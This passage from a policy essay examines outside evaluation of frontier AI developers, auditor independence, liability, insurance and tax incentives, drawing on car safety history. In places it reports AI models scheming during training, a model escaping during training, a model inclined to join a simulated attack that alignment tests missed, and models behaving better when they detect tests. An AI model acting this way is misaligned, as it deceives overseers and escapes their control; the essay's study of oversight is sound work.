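4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, people could detect that reasoning.

The argument is that these claims support the main one because a model is less likely to have learned subversion if training never rewarded it, and because the tests and internal records are direct checks for it. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the assessor would have detected any subversion that was there, so the claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection.

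Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is subversive, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2.4% if the tests catch 90% of subversive models, but only to about 15% if they catch 30%.

OpenAI will give Apollo selected training data, saved versions of models from partway through training, test results, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. The saved versions matter because a model can show signs of scheming during training and then stop showing them, so an assessor who saw only the finished model would miss them.

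An outside reviewer looks for the weakest step in a company's argument. METR did this for a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the public version could not have checked the argument as closely. METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

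A well-argued safety case can still rely on a bad test. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect that the model was severely misaligned. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which makes any test result less reliable.

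### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found it harder to agree on terms with reviewers than to promise them employee-like access. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for competitors.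 METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

OpenAI followed with four assessors on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements give much of the detail.

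| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication | Company's power to redact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing assessment of the company's risks | Close to that of internal risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can publicly dispute a cut |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert their developers undetected; six people for four months | Selected models and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
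| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement learning run | Less than METR had proposed | Independent | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
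| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access", without details | Yes, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger than any of OpenAI's, but it is the exception at Anthropic, which sorts evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

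Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because OpenAI's September escape involved a model still in training. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

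Apollo faces a different restriction. If an engineer told Apollo's team that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes casual conversations less useful, and outsiders often learn where to look from such conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

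OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That expectation is plausible because OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI decides whether to expand access.

### What redaction can hide

Redaction can leave an honest report almost impossible to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

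Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government agency, which could read the full report in confidence.

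Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is useful to readers who trust METR. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always make such a statement, keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The October arrangement, which McCandlish says is separate from the speedup study, has narrower redaction rules, so its reports should be easier for readers to check.

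### Who chooses the auditor?

In each of these arrangements, the company under examination picked its examiner. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, though it says this is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the general complaint forcefully. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

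An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to please them. Transluce has avoided this problem by taking no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. But an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission for future access. Anthropic will decide whether to give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after seeing its current review, so SecureBio has some reason to be agreeable, even if it never acts on it.

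The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories. Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. In the control group, 240 plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

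- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, many audit reports were false. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

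Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. These plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. This modest fall was concentrated among the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

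Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

### What could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest change to copy. Each frontier developer could pay a levy to a public body, which would pay the assessors. New York's law already makes large developers help pay for its oversight. For their high assurance level, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay, but a pool would be useful well before audits reach that level.

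Assigning assessors at random is harder because there are so few. METR is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how stretched these groups are. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. A random draw could also send a biology specialist to investigate hacking, and it would waste what an assessor had learned about a company's systems.

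A public body could instead choose from a list of qualified assessors for each subject, and let the company object only on stated grounds such as a security risk. This would remove most of the incentive to please the client without requiring dozens of assessors. Brundage and colleagues also recommend accreditation, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that oversees auditors, like the one for American accounting firms.

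Spot checks would only partly carry over to AI. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and expect a similar number. A second AI assessor could rerun a test on the same saved version of a model to check whether the first assessor had run it properly and reported it honestly. But two honest assessors might still disagree about whether the test was good or whether a safety case was convincing. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even a score on software tasks can depend a lot on who calculates it.

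Paying for accuracy would be the hardest feature to copy, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with an estimate of catastrophic risk. Instead, a regulator could have researchers train a model with a known hidden flaw, mix it in with ordinary models, and see which assessors find it. This would reward skill as well as honesty, but only skill at finding the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

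Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close. An honest report about an AI company can't yet lead to a comparable order. Transluce can take its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but neither can make a company fix the problems it finds. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious problems to the board, and then to a government body if the company still doesn't act. Going to the government would be much more effective if it had the legal power to block a model.

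## Can liability, insurance and tax make safety pay?

The law can make a company pay for the risk it creates and let its managers find the cheapest way to reduce it, instead of ordering the company to fix a dangerous flaw. Liability makes the company pay after an accident, insurance charges it beforehand through premiums, and taxes can charge for danger or reward safety.

### Negligence and strict liability

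Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that an AI developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples of strict liability. Someone who blasts with dynamite has to pay for injuries from the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI in much the same way.

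Negligence and strict liability differ little in how they treat a precaution that everyone knows about. If a developer skips a $10 million precaution that would have prevented $60 million of harm, a well-informed court will call that careless, so the developer pays under either rule. The rules differ when a developer takes every known precaution and its model still causes $100 million of harm. The victims bear that loss under negligence, so only strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to look for a better precaution or hold the model back.

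This matters more for AI than for most products because nobody knows yet which precautions are enough. A court may also judge reasonable care partly by what other developers do, so if they all skip a test, skipping it can look reasonable.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that American tort law had become so unpredictable by the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance. He also points out that almost all tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement. Courts therefore rarely establish what happened or set a precedent from which other developers could learn what the law requires.

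### Harm larger than the company

Neither rule works well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion trains a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth $10 billion to society. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $500 million in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the company saves money by going without it.

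Some developers are now worth more than that. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about an eighth of $10 trillion, but victims couldn't collect it, because the shares would be worth far less if Anthropic had just caused such a disaster. The $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised from the listing and a private share sale is a better guide to what it could pay quickly, and would cover about 1% of the harm.

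### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes making developers pay some of the damages before such a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked.

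In the example above, $9.5 trillion of the harm would go unpaid. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the public's expected loss is $9.5 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that the company can pay for. If the court adds $95 billion to the damages for that accident, the company expects to pay a tenth of that, which equals the public's expected loss of $9.5 billion, so the $1 billion safeguard pays for itself.

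The Hugging Face breach looks like a suitable case, because the direct loss was probably tiny compared with the catastrophe Amodei took it as a warning of.

The scheme stops working when the small accident is too unlikely. If it had only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the court would have to add $950 billion, almost twice what the company is worth. With these numbers, the small accident has to be at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe for the company to be able to pay. The scheme also can't charge a company for a danger that causes no small accident first.

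Legal doctrine is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. Adding $95 billion in punitive damages to a $100 million claim would make them 950 times the ordinary damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), by Cristian Trout, warns that Weil's proposal might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change across all of tort law.

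Trout also doubts that courts could find small accidents closely linked to the uninsurable risk. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice causes harm, but a jury can learn little from that about whether the model might help someone build a weapon. If juries guess at the link, developers will get unreliable information about what to fix.

A developer could also respond by preventing only the small accidents. Weil acknowledges this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, so he would base the punitive damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. That's the right thing to measure, but a jury would have to estimate how a precaution would have changed the odds of an event that has never occurred.

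Legislatures could write the rule into a statute, which would address some of the objections about precedent but not the constitutional one. Weil has since combined the rule with other tools. In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he proposed strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### The states against OpenAI

Ten states are now testing how far existing law reaches. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman first, on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability for a defective design, and public nuisance, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). Florida alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluation into a week to beat a Google launch. If a jury found that negligent, every developer would have to treat rushed testing as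 a legal risk. But OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and the two sides spent the summer arguing about which court should hear it.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave harmful medical advice and encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages, changes to the product and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. OpenAI replied that it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

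A recent case against Meta suggests how much OpenAI might have to pay. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of state law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The state then won another $567 million to repair the public nuisance. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so a similar total would cost it about a week's revenue. But Florida's maximum penalty is twice New Mexico's, and if several states won, the total might be large enough to change how OpenAI treats teenagers.

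Penalties of this kind add up when a product harms many people in similar ways. They give a company much less reason to prevent a rare disaster, because there are no violations to count until it happens. The exception is when a state can show that the company lied about the risk, as California alleges OpenAI did in the suit over the Hugging Face breach.

The states are therefore also asking judges for orders that would apply before a disaster. The eight states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned. Florida asked for a ban on new models without outside oversight, and in November a group of nonprofits sued five developers to stop all work on more advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. A judge who granted any of these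 requests would be acting as a licensing agency without an agency's staff or technical standards. Judges may well refuse and leave such decisions to legislators.

### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium. If a $20 billion policy has a 1% chance of paying out in full each year, the insurer has to charge at least $200 million a year. A developer that halves the risk could save $100 million a year if the insurer notices and lowers the premium.

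A manager who expects to leave in three years may ignore a 1% chance of disaster but can't ignore a $200 million bill. The bill can therefore affect even a company that can pay its own damages, which in theory already has the same incentive to prevent harm.

Insurance can also make clients more careless because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research. The paper's many examples of failure include insurers that coach employers to avoid lawsuits rather than treat their staff better, and cyber insurers that hire lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach.

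Insurers can improve safety more when companies face little other pressure to be safe. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, so Trout expects insurance to add little in those cases. It could add much more where accidents hurt third parties, though whether insurers actually improve safety there depends on several other conditions.

| What helps insurers reduce risk | Does frontier AI have it? |
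| --- | --- |
| Weak existing incentives to prevent catastrophes | Yes: companies are racing, founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's disaster would hurt them all |
| A few large clients, which are worth the cost of close inspection | Yes |
| Potential losses so large that the insurer can't wait to learn from claims | Yes |
| Clear and strict liability, so that clients can't escape by legal manoeuvring | Not yet |
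| A specialised insurer, preferably one that its clients own | No |
| Risks that the insurer can at least identify | Partly; insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of |

Trout also checked whether developers could pay for the harm they cause. The test was whether a developer could survive a bill of about $20 billion, the most that the biggest commercial insurance programmes cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from their investors. Anthropic has since raised more than five times the $20 billion used in the test.

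Trout was surprised to find that companies' inability to pay for accidents wasn't the main problem. Trout guesses that Altman and Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for market share and the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research seem to matter more.

This finding means only that the largest developers can pay for the disasters that insurers are able to cover. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover about 11%.

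Developers have much less than $20 billion of insurance. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

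Trout therefore wants a law that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes, rather than one that makes every AI company buy a small general policy. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because no outsider checks the risks of a developer that insures itself. Ideally the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. A careless member would raise everyone's premiums, so its rivals would have a reason to inspect it, and as co-owners they could vote to demand changes. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Trout also thinks a legal mandate could protect the members from antitrust suits when they agree on safety practices, which a private pact can't do.

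A mutual would still run out of money in a large enough disaster. For that case, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on risk. If the disaster were human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate, so the fee would in effect be a Pigouvian tax. The government could spend the revenue on safety research.

### Tax credits and the relabelling problem

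Tax credits can also make safety research cheaper. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit worth 25% of any increase in a company's spending on safety and security research over the previous year. The company would have to publish its findings, with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years. The group pitched it to Republicans in March 2025, when they had almost no interest in regulating AI, according to Axios.

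A company that raised its spending from $200 million to $300 million would get $25 million back. The effect on adoption would be useful but modest. If the earlier $10 million measure qualified, the developer would pay $7.5 million for it and would need to bear only an eighth of the harm, rather than a sixth, to find it worth adopting.

The baseline rule prevents companies from claiming all the research they were already doing, but it can favor uneven spending over steady spending. A company that kept spending $300 million would get nothing in the second year, while one that alternated between $200 million and $300 million would get another $25 million every two years. Comparing each year with an average of several earlier ones would reduce that problem.

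The bigger difficulty is that a company could relabel ordinary research as safety research. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. If a company reclassified $200 million of such work, it could collect $50 million in the first year without doing anything new. The proposal's eight categories make relabelling easier, because they include research on "human-AI interaction" and data privacy, which companies have commercial reasons to do.

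Arbel (2026), a law professor, concedes in *Catalytic Regulation* that it is hard to distinguish safety research from general development, partly because models often do better on safety benchmarks just by becoming more capable. He would use audits to check companies' claims. He also argues that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work. But a company could collect the subsidy without diverting it, by relabeling work it had already planned, which costs almost nothing.

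A better argument for the credit is that safety is a small share of AI research. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it 1% or 2%. The companies had money, so the credit would be meant to change how a research director allocated the next cluster of chips. The United States created a similar tax credit in 1983 for drugs that treat rare diseases, and hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades.

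*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a fuller scheme that combines a research credit with tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. This penalty improves on a simple credit, which a company could collect for its safety research while its other teams built something dangerous. But somebody would have to decide which developers are unsafe, and a company would risk only its tax benefits, however much harm its model might do.

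### Purchasing and prizes

Arbel uses the term catalytic regulation for rewards that encourage safety, including tax credits, government contracts and public honours. Customers could get a tax credit of perhaps 10% on certified AI services. The credit would apply to foreign models too, so it would give Chinese developers a reason to seek certification, which an American safety law could not easily do. Developers that led on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data.

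Buying power affects developers, but whether it promotes safety depends on what the buyer wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed that a buyer can also punish caution. An administration that disliked safety restrictions could use the same contracts to reward companies for dropping them.

Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety tools. As evidence, he cites a federal programme that gives safe workplaces a flag to fly. Their injury rates are reportedly about half the industry average, but the programme admits workplaces that already have good safety records, so the comparison doesn't show that the flag made them safer. He also says nobody can reliably fake prestige, which seems too optimistic for a field where developers already train models to do well on public leaderboards. Still,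 a medal costs almost nothing and might help a company recruit researchers who care about safety.

### A harm that has never happened

All of these instruments can help somewhat with familiar accidents. To help prevent a catastrophe, an instrument has to influence the developer before any catastrophe has occurred and reflect harm beyond what the company could pay.

| Instrument | Does it work before the first disaster? | Does it reflect harm beyond the company's worth? |
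| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence or strict liability | Only if managers take the threat of a future lawsuit seriously | No |
| Punitive damages for the larger risk | Yes, if smaller accidents come first | Yes, up to a point |
| Private insurance or a mutual | Yes, through premiums and inspections | No; cover stops at about $20 billion |
| Government fee for uninsurable risk | Yes | Yes |
| Research credit | Yes | No; it rewards spending, whatever the danger |
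| Loss of tax benefits | Yes, if officials can identify unsafe developers | No |
| Purchasing and prizes | Yes | No |

The government fee does best on this test, but only if officials can estimate the risk. If a $10 trillion disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a fee equal to the full expected harm would cost the developer $10 billion. At 1 in 100, the fee would be $100 billion, twice OpenAI's current annual revenue. The risk estimate could therefore determine whether the fee is a manageable expense or an effective ban.

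Experts can estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI only roughly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. The paper warns that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. An official couldn't use them to decide whether one company's new model was ten times as dangerous as another's.

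A fee also lets any developer that can afford it run the risk. That is acceptable for pollution, where the damage is usually limited and the money can help repair it. It is much harder to defend when the risk is of killing millions of people, which is a good reason to give governments the power to block a model even if its developer is willing to pay.

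## What made other industries adopt safety technology?

Carmakers, nuclear operators and chemical companies adopted safety measures that they had once neglected or fought. Their histories are a biased sample, because people write more about rules that worked than about rules that failed. The most useful comparison comes from 1970, when the US government ordered the same few carmakers to cut pollution and to protect passengers in crashes. Catalytic converters arrived on the 1975 models, while airbags took about two decades to become compulsory. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues that politics and the way agencies handled the rules caused the difference, rather than the cost or complexity of the technologies.

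### Car emissions

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that companies can't meet with existing technology. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% by 1976. *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) explains that Congress based these limits on health rather than cost. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

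Most carmakers met the 1975 limits with a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system where metals such as platinum help turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, the later three-way version, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides, grew out of company research in the 1950s. So Congress made companies finish and install a technology they had already begun to study.

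The 1975 limits were also much looser than the original ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadlines by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed, and it did. The interim 1975 limits were 63% lower than the limits for 1970 cars for hydrocarbons and 56% lower for carbon monoxide. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, when the EPA gave waivers to about a third of petrol cars. The nitrogen oxide limit planned for 1976 took effect in 1994.

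Despite the delays, carmakers had good reason to take the law seriously, because breaking it could cost at least seven times as much as following it. The maximum fine was $10,000 for each illegal car, while emission controls cost roughly $875 to $1,350 per car in 1981 (in 2002 dollars).

A company that sold a million cars in violation of emissions rules would have owed up to $10 billion, and its managers might have doubted that any government would bankrupt such a large employer. Chrysler spent only 10–16% as much on emissions research as General Motors (GM) or Ford. Its size may partly explain the gap, since it was the smallest of the three, but *Regulator credibility* cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have expected weak enforcement.

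Regulators also had to find out what was technically possible. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, a 1969 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. The EPA therefore made its own technical assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. An AI regulator could face the same problem if antitrust law discourages developers from sharing research.

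The EPA also had to regulate fuel suppliers, because lead in petrol ruins a converter's catalyst. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the first rules requiring unleaded petrol in cars with converters to 1974. California helped too, by using its power to set stricter limits than the federal government's. Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) calls this a major reason why converters are now standard. That supports letting states go beyond a federal AI law.

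Chen and colleagues report that carmakers tended to overestimate the costs, while regulators tended to underestimate them by a smaller amount. The researchers couldn't isolate any effect on car prices, partly because oil shocks and recessions happened at the same time. There is similar reason to suspect that an AI developer's forecast of its own safety tax is too high.

The evidence is less clear on whether the law also produced more invention. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, counted 2,108 patents for emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when the limits barely changed, and rose again in the 1990s. That pattern fits the theory, but their direct measure of regulatory pressure, the cost of compliance, didn't significantly predict emissions patents.

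An inspector can run a car on a test bench and measure its pollution in grams per mile. Inspectors could check some AI safety techniques in a similar way, for example by measuring the share of agent runs that a monitor covers, but nobody can measure how a model will behave in untested situations. Companies can also cheat on a good measurement. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that behaves better when its inputs look like a test creates the same problem, even if its developer never intended to cheat.

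### Seat belts and airbags

*Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995) recounts that the federal government required seat belts from 1968. Lee and colleagues report that by 1970 nearly four in five vehicles had belts, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them. A safety technology does little good if people can leave it off, as OpenAI did with its monitors before the Hugging Face breach.

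The road safety regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore wanted protection that worked automatically. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to provide this for front seats by July 1973. The obvious way to comply was the airbag. An inventor had filed a patent application for one in 1952, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005).

A court threw out most of the rule in 1972 because it found the crash test was not objective enough. The ruling left carmakers with the option of an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology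 was practical, which was hard to produce when few cars had it yet. A regulator that sets standards for AI models nobody has built could easily lose in court for the same reason.

GM offered airbags on some cars from 1974 to 1976 but sold only about 10,000 of them. The Reagan administration cancelled a later version of the rule in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful and said the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

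The rule that finally lasted gave carmakers more flexibility. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required automatic protection, such as airbags, in 10% of new cars for the 1987 model year, rising to 100% for 1990. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) describes two unusual features of the rule. A car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards the quota, and the whole rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed such laws, but not enough to end the rule. By 2003, 79% of front-seat occupants wore belts.

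Carmakers could meet the quota with cheap automatic belts, and many did at first. Then drivers began to want airbags. Sales of airbag-equipped cars by the three big American companies rose from just over 400,000 in 1989 to nearly 2 million in 1990. Congress made airbags compulsory after that, in a 1991 law that took full effect for cars in the 1998 model year.

Albaum argues that airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support, and that consumers wanted them only after hearing about people they had saved. He was responding to some economists' conclusion that the market had led to the adoption of airbags. Albaum was an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags, but his account fits GM's poor airbag sales in the 1970s. It is also supported by Lee and colleagues' finding that higher compliance costs were associated with more airbag patents.

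Gerard and Lave attribute the long delay to NHTSA's ability to postpone its own deadlines. The EPA needed an act of Congress for anything beyond its one-year extension, so carmakers had more to gain from lobbying NHTSA. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation ignores the work carmakers and their suppliers still had to do together to develop the technology. Both explanations could be partly right.

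The airbag rule also led to deaths. NHTSA tested whether airbags could protect adults who weren't wearing belts, so manufacturers made the airbags inflate with great force, which endangered children and small women sitting too close. Deaths from airbags peaked at 53 in 1997 and fell to 6 in 2002, after manufacturers reduced the force and parents moved children to the back seat. The rule was still well worth having, because airbags had saved about 14,000 people by January 2004. But the test represented only some of the people in the car. An AI regulator that tests a model only against skilled attackers could similarly miss how the model's safeguards affect ordinary users.

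Seat belts have saved more lives than any other vehicle safety technology. NHTSA estimates that such technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than 330,000 of those to seat belts.

Liability did little to speed up the adoption of airbags. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal safety rules blocked lawsuits over older cars sold without airbags, even though the 1966 safety law said that meeting a federal standard didn't exempt a company from common-law liability (Insurance Journal, 2000). Amodei wants AI regulation on top of existing liability, and this case suggests Congress would have to word such a law very carefully to preserve that liability.

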